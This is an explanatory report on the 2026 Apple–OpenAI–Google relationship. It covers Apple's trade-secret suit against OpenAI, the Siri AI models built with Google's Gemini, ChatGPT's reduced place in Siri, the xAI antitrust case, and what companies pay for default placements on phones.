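In late October Davila ordered OpenAI to give Apple more information about its recruiting and its employees' use of devices and tools, according to AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026). OpenAI has asked him to dismiss the whole case, and no ruling on that request had been reported by early December.

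OpenAI has made a similar accusation against Apple. Hours before the October hearing, it told the court that a former employee, who had come from Apple and since returned there, had sent "over a hundred highly confidential files" to personal accounts. The files allegedly concerned at least one unreleased device, and OpenAI said the employee had presented its product plans to senior Apple executives. Apple replied that it had found no evidence of this and that OpenAI was trying to distract the court. OpenAI asked for time to investigate and possibly file its own claims.

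The companies may well settle before a trial. Apple settled with the chip startup Rivos two years after suing it over similar allegations, and Waymo's case against Uber over self-driving technology also ended in a settlement, according to JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI’s hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit* (2026). OpenAI has more reason than Apple to want a quick end to the dispute, because it is preparing to sell shares to the public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion.

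### The agreement that survived

Apple excluded its ChatGPT agreement with OpenAI from its July lawsuit, writing in a footnote that the companies have "a commercial relationship" and that their written agreement on ChatGPT "is not at issue here". OpenAI's contract complaint had become public two months earlier, but Apple gave no sign that either side had ended the deal. ChatGPT was still available through Siri after Apple released its new software in September. The 2024 agreement therefore appears to remain in force, although neither company has said when it expires.

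By the autumn, Apple and OpenAI were opponents in one federal case while still defending their agreement together against xAI in another. Siri continued to send questions to ChatGPT.

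## What Apple released with Google's help, and where ChatGPT now sits, June to November 2026

Apple put ChatGPT into Siri because it had no chatbot of its own, and its executives were still defending that choice a year later. In a June 2025 interview carried by AppleInsider, one of them said Apple had offered people ChatGPT because "that was the best one". Craig Federighi said around the same time that "this wasn't about us building a chatbot", according to Tom's Guide's *Apple's Craig Federighi on Siri AI* (2026).

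The Siri AI that Apple showed on 8 June 2026 has its own app, where people can type to Siri, attach files and reopen old conversations, much as they do in ChatGPT. MacRumors' *Craig Federighi Explains Why Apple Pivoted to a Siri Chatbot App* (2026) called this a pivot. Apple's Craig Federighi still prefers to describe Siri as a "conversational tool" built into the rest of the phone. Whether Siri is called a chatbot or a conversational tool probably matters more to Apple than to OpenAI, whose chatbot had been in Siri to answer questions Siri couldn't.

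### Four jobs that ChatGPT used to do

By 2025 Apple's software used ChatGPT to answer general questions for Siri, write text from scratch in Writing Tools, explain what the camera was pointing at, and make pictures in Image Playground. Apple now does all four with its own models.

The change is clearest with general questions. Siri AI should be able to write the five-course salmon menu from the 2024 demonstration without ChatGPT. Fortune (2026) reported that it can also use current information from the web and the user's own data.

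The market research firm IDC (2026) noted that Siri AI can write complete drafts and pick up the user's style. Previously, people who wanted Writing Tools to compose something new had to use ChatGPT. IDC thought that if Siri AI worked as well as it had in the demonstration, Apple was giving away the kind of tool people had been paying other companies for.

Apple rebuilt Image Playground too. According to Apple (2026), it can now make photorealistic pictures, and users can edit part of a picture by circling it and describing the change. Siri AI also has its own tools for Visual Intelligence, the camera feature.

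These features are free, but Apple sets daily limits on some of them, including image generation. Most paid iCloud+ plans come with higher limits, so Apple can now sell additional AI use to heavy users, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT subscriptions.

Siri AI is weaker at long, multi-step jobs that an assistant does on its own. Federighi said it was "very early days" for those, according to Axios' *Apple's Siri AI is both cool and 2 years too late* (2026), which described Apple's features as mostly about gathering information. One of Apple's examples was a useful but much smaller task, in which Siri took camping recommendations from an email and added them to a packing list in Notes.

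### Who can use it

The September release worked only in English. According to *iOS 27.2 and iPadOS 27.2* (Tsai, 2026), iOS 27.2 added French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish on 26 October. That brings the total to six of the 16 languages Apple Intelligence supports, counting simplified and traditional Chinese separately.

In the European Union, Siri AI works on the Mac and the Vision Pro headset but not on the iPhone, iPad or Apple Watch. AppleInsider's *Siri AI expands to five more languages* (2026) reported that it was still missing from European iPhones when the new languages arrived. French speakers can therefore use it on an iPhone in Montreal but not in Paris. Apple said in June that neither Siri AI nor the other new Apple Intelligence features would be available in China while it worked through regulatory requirements.

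iPhones without Siri AI presumably still have the older Siri, which offers ChatGPT when it can't answer. If so, ChatGPT's original role has survived best among iPhone owners in the EU and people who use Siri in languages Siri AI doesn't support.

Apple is also putting Siri AI into cheaper hardware. In October it announced a $149 HomePod mini with the new assistant, MacRumors reported.

### The five models

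Apple's first generation of models, in 2024, had one on-device language model and a larger one for servers, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple’s new Foundation Models explained* (2026). The third generation has five models, which Apple describes in a research post as "custom-built in collaboration with Google".

| Model | Size and design | Where it runs | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | 3 billion parameters, all used for every request | On the device | General text and image understanding |
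| AFM 3 Core Advanced | 20 billion parameters, 1 to 4 billion used at a time | On Apple's most capable devices | Siri's new voices, dictation |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Size not published; mixture of experts | Apple chips in Private Cloud Compute | Most server requests |
| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Size not published | Apple chips in Private Cloud Compute | Making and editing pictures |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Size not published | Nvidia chips in Google Cloud, under Private Cloud Compute | Using tools, complex reasoning |

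Core Advanced has the most unusual design. Apple keeps the 20-billion-parameter model in flash storage, where a phone or Mac keeps photos and files, and loads only the parts a request needs into working memory. A model that size would normally have to fit entirely in working memory, leaving less for other apps. A small block processes the prompt and picks a set of experts, or specialised sub-networks, which the device loads alongside a group of shared experts that are always in use.

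Most mixture-of-experts models choose experts for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. Flash storage is too slow to load experts that often, so Core Advanced keeps the same experts for a stretch of text before choosing again.

*Exploring Apple's On-Device Model* (Simon, 2026) tested Core Advanced on a MacBook Pro in October. Apple's licence forbids taking the software apart, so Simon measured what the Mac read from storage and how much memory and power it used. The model switched to new experts about every 32 tokens. After a long request, it and the smaller models that check requests for safety held 2.0 GiB of memory, compared with about 15 GiB for an ordinary open model of the same class.

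Simon also found that all 20 billion parameters fit in a 4.95 GB file. That is about two bits per parameter, compared with the 16 developers commonly use before compression. Apple says in its post that it trained the models to stay accurate after this kind of compression.

The design saves memory and power, but the model is weak at some tasks. On 20 maths problems it used about a third as much energy as the most efficient open model Simon ran, but it came last of the four models he tested. In its guide, Apple tells developers to avoid using the on-device model for basic maths, code or logical reasoning. People often ask ChatGPT for help with all three, so Siri AI has to rely on its server models for them.

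### Apple's own test results

Apple's own graders compared the new models' answers with those from the old models. The percentages below don't add up to 100 because graders often had no preference.

| Comparison | Preferred the new model | Preferred the old one |
|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core, text | 45.6% | 23.3% |
| AFM 3 Cloud, text | 64.7% | 8.7% |
| AFM 3 Cloud, understanding images | 37.8% | 9.6% |
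| AFM 3 Core Advanced, dictation | 44.7% | 17.6% |

The server model improved most. When graders had a preference on text, they chose AFM 3 Cloud about 88% of the time. Apple also scored the answers one at a time, and overall satisfaction was roughly 36% higher than with the 2025 server model.

Cloud Pro, the model in Google's data centres, scored only about 10% higher than AFM 3 Cloud on text and 14% higher on images, so Apple may rarely need Google's computers for ordinary questions. Apple says it uses Cloud Pro for harder work, such as operating tools over several steps, but the post includes no figures for such tasks.

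The improvement over the old models is probably real, given the size of the gap on AFM 3 Cloud. But all these tests compare Apple's new models only with its own older ones. Unlike the 2025 results, the June 2026 post has no comparison with an OpenAI model, or with Claude or Gemini, so it doesn't show whether Siri AI answers questions as well as ChatGPT, which Siri used to call on. Apple produced the figures while the models were still in development and promised more results in a technical report later in the summer.

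### How Gemini got into the models

In its press release, Apple said it built the models "in collaboration with Google and its Gemini models". Its research post from the same day credits Google but doesn't mention Gemini. Amar Subramanya gave the most specific account, telling reporters that Apple refined four of the five models using Gemini's outputs.

According to the research post, Apple first trained a common starting model on TPUs, Google's own AI chips, which it rented through Google's cloud. It then specialised that model into the five versions and improved them using examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for doing well. Finally, Apple compressed each version for the chips that would run it.

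Apple hasn't said at which step it used Gemini's outputs. The word "refined" suggests the stage after the initial training, when Gemini could have supplied many of the example answers. The post lists "synthetic data" (computer-generated data) among the training materials, and Gemini's outputs would qualify.

Simon found one trace of Google in the finished software. Core Advanced divides text into tokens using the same 262,144-entry vocabulary as Gemma 3, one of Google's open models. Developers choose a vocabulary before they start training, so Apple had probably settled on Google's before it trained Core Advanced. A shared vocabulary also makes distillation easier, because the smaller model can learn from the probability the larger one assigned to each possible next token, as well as from the token it produced. But anyone can download Gemma's vocabulary, so this doesn't prove that Apple started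 from a Google model.

The fifth model, Cloud Pro, is the least well explained. Owen (2026) writes in *Apple's Third-Generation Foundation Models* that Apple refined it with Gemini's outputs, which conflicts with Subramanya's statement that it was the exception. Subramanya's statement is more reliable because Owen's article is a secondhand summary for developers.

If Cloud Pro is the exception, it may be because it is closer to Gemini than the others. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Google was building a custom Gemini model for Apple, and such a model wouldn't need to learn from Gemini. This is only a guess. Apple says all five models had the same starting point but doesn't say who made it, and it hasn't confirmed that any of them is the 1.2-trillion-parameter model in Bloomberg's reports.

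### "Based on Gemini" in January, "none" in June

In January, Apple and Google said that Apple's next models would be based on Gemini, and on 8 June the press concluded that Apple had delivered them. MacRumors, for example, ran the headline *Apple Reveals New AI Architecture Built Around Google Gemini Models* (2026). A day later, MacDailyNews published *New Apple Foundation Models contain 'none' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026).

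Both headlines are defensible, because Federighi's "none" covered only Google's assistant and the models Google deploys to its own customers. He didn't deny that Gemini helped train Apple's models, and his wording doesn't rule out a Gemini model made only for Apple.

"Based on" was a generous description if Gemini mainly supplied good answers to learn from. Many readers in January must have imagined Gemini itself running inside Siri. Both companies had reasons for their wording, since Google was getting an endorsement in January and Apple wanted people to see the product it presented in June as its own.

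Apple pays Google, reportedly about $1 billion a year, and Google hosts the machines that run Cloud Pro. Google's technology also reaches users directly in a small way, because Apple marks the pictures its AI makes or edits with SynthID, a hidden watermark that Google developed.

Google doesn't gain the users, and Apple says Google doesn't see their requests. Google may have seen the prompts Apple gave Gemini to produce training material, but those shouldn't have included customers' requests, because Apple says it doesn't train its models on people's private data or interactions.

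### Reaching ChatGPT in iOS 27

ChatGPT is still available through Siri. *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT* (Mendes, 2026) describes how to reach it from the new Siri app in June's test version. The user opens the app, presses and holds the text field, taps "Ask…" and picks ChatGPT from a pop-up that also lists Siri. Users can also ask Siri for ChatGPT by name, as before.

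| | iOS 18.2 | iOS 27 with Siri AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who brings up ChatGPT | The user, or Siri when it judges that ChatGPT might help | The user |
| By voice | "Ask ChatGPT…", or accept Siri's offer | Ask for ChatGPT by name |
| In the Siri app | No such app | Hold the text field, tap "Ask…", choose ChatGPT |
| If the user does nothing special | Siri may offer ChatGPT | Siri AI answers |

The first row matters most. Users now have to ask for ChatGPT, so those who still reach it through Siri already know they want it, and many presumably have the ChatGPT app.

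The Siri app now lists ChatGPT next to Siri in a menu, a placement it lacked before. OpenAI had complained that Apple hid ChatGPT, and the menu might have partly addressed this if it were easier to find. But the app opens with Siri selected, and users have to press and hold the text field to open the menu, which few people think to do.

### Extensions, and the chatbots that didn't arrive

Other outside models were supposed to be available alongside ChatGPT by now. Bloomberg's *Apple to Let Users Choose Rival AI Models Across iOS 27 Features* (2026) reported in May that the Extensions system would let people choose among several outside models for writing, editing and making pictures, and that Apple was working on something similar for Siri.

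Any AI company that added support could take part, according to MacRumors' *iOS 27 Will Let You Pick Claude or Gemini Instead of ChatGPT* (2026). Users would install the company's app from the App Store and then choose it in Settings, where Apple would provide download links. 9to5Mac's *iOS 27 will let you choose between Gemini, Claude, and more* added that Siri could use a different voice for each company's model, so people could hear which one was answering.

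Apple didn't announce any of this in June. *WWDC 2026 was Apple's AI renaissance* (Tom's Guide, 2026) called it the important feature still missing from iOS 27.

In September, as the software came out, someone using the name "pdfu" found a mechanism called Model Delegation in Apple's private code. It let Claude appear in Siri the same way the built-in ChatGPT does, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Siri AI Can Be Swapped Out for Claude, ChatGPT, Code Shows* (2026). TechSpot's *A hidden feature suggests Apple might let you replace Siri* (2026) described a settings page for choosing which model handles writing and images.

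Apple had built much of the system but doesn't appear to have opened it to customers. Tsai's summary of what iOS 27.2 added in October includes new languages for Siri AI and profiles for the Apple TV app, but no new chatbots. Apple hasn't published terms for other companies, so it isn't publicly known whether those companies would pay Apple anything beyond its usual share of subscription revenue.

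An iPhone owner can ask Siri for ChatGPT by name but apparently still can't ask for Gemini, even though Google helped build the models behind Siri AI. In January several writers expected the deal to bring Google's chatbot into Siri at OpenAI's expense, but that hadn't happened by the autumn.

This should give OpenAI little comfort, because its contract doesn't make ChatGPT the only chatbot in Siri, and Apple could add others with an ordinary software update. Even then, Claude and Gemini would compete with ChatGPT only for the questions that people deliberately send away from Siri.

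### How good the new Siri is

How many questions people send elsewhere depends on whether they're happy with Siri's answers. Early opinions were mostly favourable. Federico Viticci, who runs the Apple site MacStories, used the test version for a month and concluded that Siri AI was much better than the old Siri and would "(probably) be a massive success". In *Siri AI and Apple’s Trickle-Up Strategy* (2026), he also called Siri AI's chatbot abilities a "serious threat to OpenAI".

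In the week of the September release, the technology journalist David Pogue tried 125 requests with Siri, as Christoffel (2026) reported in *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone*. If the "100+" in the headline counts the requests that worked, at least 80% succeeded. That would be impressive for an assistant that people had long used mainly for timers, though someone exploring what a product can do will tend to pick requests it might handle.

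TechRadar's *Siri AI vs ChatGPT* is the test most relevant to OpenAI's problem. The writer gave Siri AI five tasks that normally went to ChatGPT's voice mode. They hadn't been "expecting it to be this good" and said it was changing how they used AI. OpenAI has to fear results like this, where a regular ChatGPT user finds Siri good enough. But the test covers only one person and five tasks, and professional technology reviewers switch products more readily than most people.

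None of this is a proper comparison. A useful one would ask both assistants several hundred ordinary questions and have people judge the answers without knowing which assistant gave each one.

### Apple's claim that Siri needn't win

Apple's managers argued in October that such a comparison would miss the point. John Ternus, who had succeeded Tim Cook as chief executive, argued that Siri's biggest advantage isn't intelligence (Tom's Guide, *Apple says Siri doesn't need to beat ChatGPT*). He also told Wired that he wasn't worried about Siri falling behind (Blake, 2026, *Apple’s New CEO Isn’t Worried About Siri Falling Behind on AI*). Greg Joswiak, the head of marketing, said Apple had built its AI for regular people, and contrasted them with the Silicon Valley "lunatic fringe" who praise tools like Claude and Grok (AppleInsider, 2026, *Joswiak*).

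A company with a weaker model would probably say this whether or not it was true. But Apple has an advantage that OpenAI can't easily copy. IDC pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic have only recently begun to collect personal context about their users, while Apple's devices hold years of messages, photos and email.

Apple also seems content to leave the most ambitious tasks to others for now. Ternus said Apple wants Siri AI to offer agentic tools, which act for the user with little supervision, but only once Apple is sure that people understand the risks, according to AppleInsider's *Siri AI will not get real chatbots until Apple can secure them* (2026). That leaves OpenAI the customers who want an AI to write software or spend an hour on research, and they are probably the most willing to pay.

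OpenAI has less reason to be reassured about everyone else. The regular people Joswiak referred to are much the same group as the casual ChatGPT users Benedict Evans described in January, and Siri AI only has to answer their questions well enough that they don't open another app.

ChatGPT's place in Siri got worse in 2026, even though Apple kept its promise to leave the feature in. Siri stopped offering to use ChatGPT unprompted, which had been OpenAI's best chance of reaching people who didn't already use it, and OpenAI gained a menu item that most people won't find. Google's help let Apple make this change sooner, but Apple had wanted Siri to answer questions itself since before it signed with either company.

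## The xAI lawsuit and the evidence on how much ChatGPT in Siri was used

Most of the public evidence on how much people used ChatGPT through Siri comes from a lawsuit over whether the feature was unfair to other chatbots. Elon Musk's AI company xAI and X Corp., which runs his social network X, sued Apple and OpenAI in federal court in Fort Worth, Texas, on 25 August 2025. In *Elon Musk sues Apple and OpenAI, alleging they are stifling AI competition*, Liedtke (2025) traced the suit to a threat Musk made two weeks earlier, when he accused Apple of favouring ChatGPT in its App Store rankings.

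### What Musk's companies alleged

According to X Corp. and xAI's *Complaint* (2025), Apple had 65% of the smartphone market and OpenAI had at least 80% of the market for generative AI chatbots. xAI's Grok had no more than a few percent.

X Corp. and xAI mainly argued that only OpenAI benefited from "billions of user prompts" from hundreds of millions of iPhones, because ChatGPT was the only chatbot built into them. They reasoned that a chatbot's maker trains on these questions and instructions, so more users lead to a better chatbot, which attracts still more users. They called the arrangement exclusive and said it had kept Grok from growing.

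Although iPhone users can install Grok from the App Store, xAI argued that an app doesn't have the same "functionality, usability, and integration" as a chatbot inside Siri, according to MacRumors' *Apple and OpenAI Must Face xAI Lawsuit Over Siri Integration* (2025). xAI also said it had asked to be included in Apple Intelligence and that Apple had refused.

The companies also argued that Apple helped OpenAI hold back rival chatbots to protect the iPhone. Musk wants to turn X into a "super app", one program for messaging, payments, shopping and much else. Such an app would need a good chatbot, and on the companies' theory, people who did everything in it could switch to a cheaper phone without losing much. The complaint cites Eddy Cue, Apple's head of services, who had worried that AI might do to the iPhone what the iPhone did to Nokia.

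The argument that Apple wanted to protect the iPhone from AI companies is the less convincing half of the case. OpenAI was an odd company for Apple to strengthen, because it was developing a device with Jony Ive that many analysts thought could eventually challenge the iPhone. Liedtke pointed out that X Corp. and xAI didn't mention this device.

X Corp. and xAI also accused Apple of ranking rival chatbots too low in the App Store and taking too long to review their updates. Liedtke noted that DeepSeek and Perplexity had reached the top of Apple's AI rankings, at least in some countries, after Apple announced its deal with OpenAI. So Apple evidently wasn't reserving first place for ChatGPT, although it could still have treated Grok unfairly.

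### The legal theory

The suit rests mainly on the Sherman Act, the basic US antitrust law. Section 1 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Section 2 forbids monopolising a market or conspiring to do so. X Corp. and xAI added a similar claim under Texas law. They asked for a court order against the arrangement and for treble damages (three times their proven losses). The damages could come to billions of dollars, according to JURIST's *X targets Apple and OpenAI in antitrust lawsuit*.

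An exclusive contract isn't illegal in itself. A shop may stock only one brand of cola, for example, and the other brands can sell elsewhere. But an exclusive contract can be illegal if it closes off so much of the market that competitors can't reach enough customers to compete properly.

JURIST identified the 2001 ruling against Microsoft as the suit's main precedent. Microsoft had used exclusive deals with internet providers to keep a rival web browser away from users. The appeals court said a Section 1 violation usually requires a contract to close off roughly 40% or 50% of the market, though a monopolist's contract can violate Section 2 at a lower share. The number of prompts Siri sent to OpenAI therefore matters a great deal.

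xAI must also prove what lawyers call antitrust injury. It would have to show that it lost business because Apple and OpenAI reduced competition, and not because people simply preferred ChatGPT.

### What Apple and OpenAI replied

At the end of September, Apple and OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case. Apple called the allegations "speculation on top of speculation", according to MacRumors' *Apple Files Motion to Dismiss xAI Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Deal*. It said its intention to work with other chatbots after OpenAI's was "widely known". It also argued that xAI was in effect demanding that Apple partner with every chatbot, regardless of quality or safety, and that antitrust law doesn't require this.

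Ars Technica's *OpenAI mocks Musk’s math in suit over iPhone/ChatGPT integration* (2025) reports that Musk's companies had argued that the integration gave OpenAI exclusive access to billions of prompts it could train on. They started from an estimate of 1.5 billion Siri requests a day. OpenAI replied that only the latest iPhones had the feature, that their owners had to opt in, and that OpenAI could train on someone's requests only if that person had linked a ChatGPT account. The true number was therefore an unknown "fraction of a fraction of a fraction" of 1.5 billion, in the words Ars Technica quotes.

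OpenAI also objected that xAI had used a year-old estimate of the number of prompts while describing the industry's growth as exponential. The objection matters most if xAI was comparing Siri's requests with the total for all chatbots, because in a fast-growing market an old total is too small and makes Siri's share look too big.

### The prompt argument in numbers

OpenAI didn't say how large any of its three fractions was. The table below works through the argument with three sets of percentages, **all assumed for illustration**. Only the 1.5 billion comes from the case. The last row accounts for something OpenAI's phrase leaves out, that even with ChatGPT switched on, Siri sent it only some requests.

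| Step | Low guess | Middle guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged Siri requests a day | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion |
| From devices that can run the feature | 10%: 150 million | 20%: 300 million | 50%: 750 million |
| From people who turned it on | 10%: 15 million | 25%: 75 million | 60%: 450 million |
| From people who linked an account | 20%: 3 million | 30%: 22.5 million | 60%: 270 million |
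| Actually passed to ChatGPT | 2%: 60,000 | 5%: 1.1 million | 20%: 54 million |

The high result is 900 times the low one, so the range is too wide to estimate how many prompts OpenAI received. But even the high guesses, which are generous for a feature that was off by default, give OpenAI less than 4% of the requests in xAI's starting figure.

If we also assume that ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users each sent an average of one message a day, the high guess would equal about 7% of ChatGPT's daily messages and the middle guess about 0.14%. Neither share looks large enough to give OpenAI a decisive advantage in training data.

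xAI could reasonably object to the row about linked accounts. A question that goes to ChatGPT is one that Grok didn't get, whether or not OpenAI may keep it. Without that row, the middle guess rises to 3.75 million requests a day and the high one to 90 million. On the same assumption about ChatGPT's traffic, 90 million is about 11%, still far from the 40% or 50% in the Microsoft ruling, and the share would be smaller still if the total included other chatbots.

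More people own a suitable phone each year, so a share that was small in 2025 could have become large later if Siri had kept sending people to ChatGPT. In August 2025, a competitor could reasonably have worried about this.

### The judge lets the case continue

Judge Mark Pittman refused to dismiss the suit on 13 November 2025. According to iClarified's *Judge Allows Elon Musk's Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple and OpenAI to Proceed* (2025), he considered the issues "more well-suited" to summary judgment, when a judge reviews the evidence and decides whether a jury needs to resolve anything. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Apple Lose Bid to Toss Musk xAI Suit Over Competition* (2025) reported that he gave no fuller explanation in his order but told both sides to submit further filings on their positions.

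The ruling is weak evidence of who is right, because at that stage a judge assumes that the facts in a complaint are true and decides only whether they could amount to a violation. OpenAI's argument about the fractions was largely about facts, so resolving it was always likely to require evidence.

### Apple settles

On 14 September 2026, the day Apple released Siri AI, Musk's companies asked the court to drop their claims against Apple. xAI was by then part of SpaceX and calling itself SpaceXAI. The companies gave no reasons in the request and didn't mention a settlement, according to Claims Journal's *Musk’s X Corp and SpaceXAI Resolve Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple* (2026), but later filings confirmed one. The claims against OpenAI continued. *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed* (Constantin, 2026) cautions that a voluntary dismissal is not a finding.

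The next day, OpenAI, left to defend the agreement alone, asked to see the settlement. It argued that the terms might undermine SpaceXAI's remaining claims, according to Law360's *SpaceXAI, Apple Must Show Texas Judge Antitrust Deal Terms*. If Apple had promised Grok a place in Siri, for example, SpaceXAI would have had trouble telling a jury that OpenAI was keeping Grok out. Any payment by Apple could matter too, because a defendant that stays in an antitrust conspiracy case can be liable for all the damages, less whatever the others have paid.

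Pittman told Apple and Musk's companies to give him a copy of the settlement to read in private. Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms* reports that he then denied OpenAI's request to see it because he found it irrelevant to the case against OpenAI. AppleInsider's *OpenAI won't get to see terms of settlement between Apple and SpaceXAI* (2026) covered the decision on 18 September. The ruling is weak evidence that Apple made no promise about Grok and Siri, since a judge would probably have considered such a promise relevant, but this is only an inference because the settlement isn't public.

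### "Dramatically underperforming"

On 23 September, a court filing became public in which OpenAI gave its first on-the-record account of how ChatGPT in Siri had performed. OpenAI wrote that by the time xAI sued, "it was clear that Apple's integration of ChatGPT was dramatically underperforming", as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI admits ChatGPT in Siri was ‘dramatically underperforming’*.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *关系是这样破裂的？* (2026), summarising the Financial Times, gives the most detail. OpenAI had hoped that Apple's promotion and the association with its brand would produce a "halo effect", and that Apple Intelligence users would buy more subscriptions. A month after the launch, it thought the feature had started slowly and cut its forecast of weekly users. By summer 2025, it considered the result far below expectations. InternetUA's *OpenAI визнала слабкий попит на ChatGPT в інтеграції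 із Siri* (2026) specifies that the forecast was for the additional weekly users OpenAI hoped to gain through Apple.

Neither article gives the old forecast, the new one or the actual number of users. Homola (2026), in *Propadák jako alibi?*, explains that the key figures are blacked out in the public version of the filing. InternetUA reports that parts about talks between Apple and OpenAI in March 2026 are also hidden. The public filing therefore shows which way the evidence points, but not the amounts.

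Some headlines overstated this evidence. Homola's was that nobody used ChatGPT in Siri, and TechRadar's was that OpenAI had revealed "just how little we were using Apple Intelligence". But OpenAI was judging the feature against its own expectations, which were reportedly enormous. If it had expected 50 million extra weekly users and got 5 million (both numbers are invented), it could fairly have called that a dramatic failure, even though most app developers would be delighted with 5 million.

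Few iPhone owners could use the feature in January 2025, which partly explains the slow first month, although OpenAI presumably knew about those limits when it made its forecast. OpenAI's disappointment in the summer is stronger evidence, because by then Apple had had time to reach more people.

### How far to believe OpenAI

Low usage helps OpenAI in the Texas lawsuit because it suggests that the agreement with Apple couldn't have done much harm to Grok. It also supports OpenAI's complaint in May 2026 that Apple had done too little to promote ChatGPT. AppleInsider's *ChatGPT as an extension in Siri dramatically underperformed, says OpenAI* (2026) connects the two, describing the filing as those earlier complaints finally "put to paper".

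There are still good reasons to believe the general claim. OpenAI cut its forecast about seven months before Musk's companies sued and well over a year before its own complaint against Apple became public, so it probably didn't make the cut with either dispute in mind. SpaceXAI's lawyers can also demand the underlying records and would have reason to tell a jury if OpenAI had misdescribed them.

Nobody has published independent figures. Apple counts the requests that Siri sends to ChatGPT but has not released the totals. Until September, it also had the same reason as OpenAI to want the number to look small in court. Outside firms that estimate website and app traffic probably can't help much, because a question asked through Siri opens neither the ChatGPT site nor the app.

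The other reports of low usage aren't independent either. The Decoder's unnamed source on traffic and the internal studies that AppleInsider described most likely both come from inside OpenAI. They match the filing, but all of this evidence could reflect only what OpenAI believes about its own product.

OpenAI's two uses of the evidence also conflict. To win damages from Apple, it would have to show that a well-designed and well-promoted ChatGPT in Siri would have brought in many subscribers. But if a place in Siri can be worth billions of dollars a year, then being shut out could have harmed Grok a great deal. OpenAI would rather tell a Texas jury that a place in Siri turned out not to matter. It can reconcile the two positions by saying that the place mattered little because Apple handled it badly, and antitrust cases do depend largely on what actually happened. Still, SpaceXAI's lawyers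 will surely quote the May complaint to the jury if they can.

OpenAI also argued in the filing that its market share had been falling while ChatGPT was in Siri. It named Google, Anthropic, Meta and Grok among the competitors gaining users, 凤凰网 reports. A falling share is hard to reconcile with the complaint's description of a monopolist whose competitors couldn't grow, particularly if Grok was growing. It doesn't rule out an illegal agreement, though, since the share might have fallen faster without one.

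### Was the arrangement exclusive?

OpenAI asked Apple for two years of exclusivity and Apple refused, according to InternetUA's account of the filing. The contract was non-exclusive and allowed Apple to add similar products. This is the best evidence yet on whether the deal was exclusive, and it contradicts the simplest version of xAI's claim, that the two companies signed an agreement to keep others out.

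But ChatGPT has been the only outside chatbot in Siri for nearly two years, though OpenAI has no contractual right to exclusivity. Liedtke's 2025 statement that the partnership was "currently" exclusive was therefore true in practice.

Courts can treat an arrangement as exclusive based on how it works in practice. SpaceXAI would then need to show that Apple kept Grok out because of OpenAI, and there is little public evidence of this. Apple didn't add Gemini or Claude to Siri as chatbots either, though it had talked about adding Gemini since 2024, so it may simply have been slow. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's executives also worried that Apple would quickly find another AI partner and that they would lose their head start with Apple's customers. They would have had little reason to worry if they had a private understanding with Apple.

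Apple's choice of Gemini supports OpenAI less directly than it seems to. It shows that Apple was free to make a large AI deal with OpenAI's main competitor. But Google supplied technology for Siri's own models, and xAI's complaint was about which chatbot Siri could call. Apple could have made the Google deal even if a contract had made ChatGPT the only outside chatbot in Siri. The refusal of the two-year term and the clause allowing similar products are much stronger evidence for OpenAI.

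The Gemini deal does more to undermine xAI's account of Apple's motives. xAI alleged in its complaint that Apple needed OpenAI to protect the iPhone from AI. Less than five months later, Apple announced that it would build its models on Google's technology, and by July 2026 it was suing OpenAI. Apple may have changed its mind, but one would not expect a committed co-conspirator to act this way.

Since the deal, Siri AI no longer offers ChatGPT unprompted, so a court order that let Grok in on the same terms would be worth less than in 2025. Damages for the earlier period are a separate matter. If Apple and OpenAI did break the law in 2025, Apple's later deal with Google wouldn't undo the harm.

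### The trial in March 2027

A Fort Worth jury is due to hear the case, now called X Corp. and SpaceXAI v. OpenAI, in March 2027, with Pittman presiding, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), which relays a Reuters report from late November. It will be the second trial between Musk and OpenAI in less than a year, after an Oakland jury in May 2026 rejected his claim that OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose.

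OpenAI has chosen Gary Bornstein of the law firm Cravath, Swaine & Moore as its lead trial lawyer. Bornstein, who will be defending OpenAI's contract with Apple, also leads Epic Games's case against Apple over the App Store. John Hughes of Bartlit Beck will be the lead lawyer for Musk's companies.

A trial could make the usage figures public. SpaceXAI has to prove how much of the market the agreement closed off, which is difficult without saying how many prompts Siri sent to ChatGPT. Pittman could still keep the exact numbers sealed.

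## How AI companies compete for places on phones after the deal

To win damages from OpenAI, SpaceXAI will have to convince a jury that a place inside Siri is valuable. The prices companies pay for places on phones are some evidence of how valuable that place is.

### Who pays whom

| Arrangement | Who pays | Reported amount a year | Amount per iPhone user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Search as Safari's default | Google | About $20 billion | About $13 |
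| Gemini technology for Apple's models | Apple | About $1 billion | About 67 cents |
| ChatGPT in Siri | Neither, apart from Apple's cut of subscriptions | Nothing | Nothing |

The last column shows each total divided by the 1.5 billion iPhone users that Kahn and Nolan cite. These figures are rough because Safari also runs on iPads and Macs.

Google pays Apple because Apple chooses which search engine handles questions typed into Safari's address bar. If Apple chose Bing, Google could immediately lose many searches. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) describes the payment as a share of the advertising revenue from Safari searches, so Apple earns more when its customers search more.

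According to PBS, Google pays more than $26 billion a year for all its default deals. The California Lawyers Association lists Mozilla, Verizon, AT&T, Samsung and Motorola among the other companies that have made such deals. If the $20 billion figure is right, Apple gets most of the money and has come to depend on it. Apple's profits would drop if it switched to a search engine that brought in less.

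Apple's fee for Gemini is a twentieth as large, which is better evidence of competition among the suppliers than of how badly Apple needed a model. Apple had already missed its deadline for the new Siri, and a company in that position would pay a great deal if only one supplier could help, but Apple had at least three to choose from.

The unpaid ChatGPT arrangement was risky for OpenAI because Apple had little to lose by neglecting the feature. Apple loses income if people stop using Google in Safari, but when Siri stopped offering ChatGPT, Apple risked only its cut of some subscriptions, which were apparently few.

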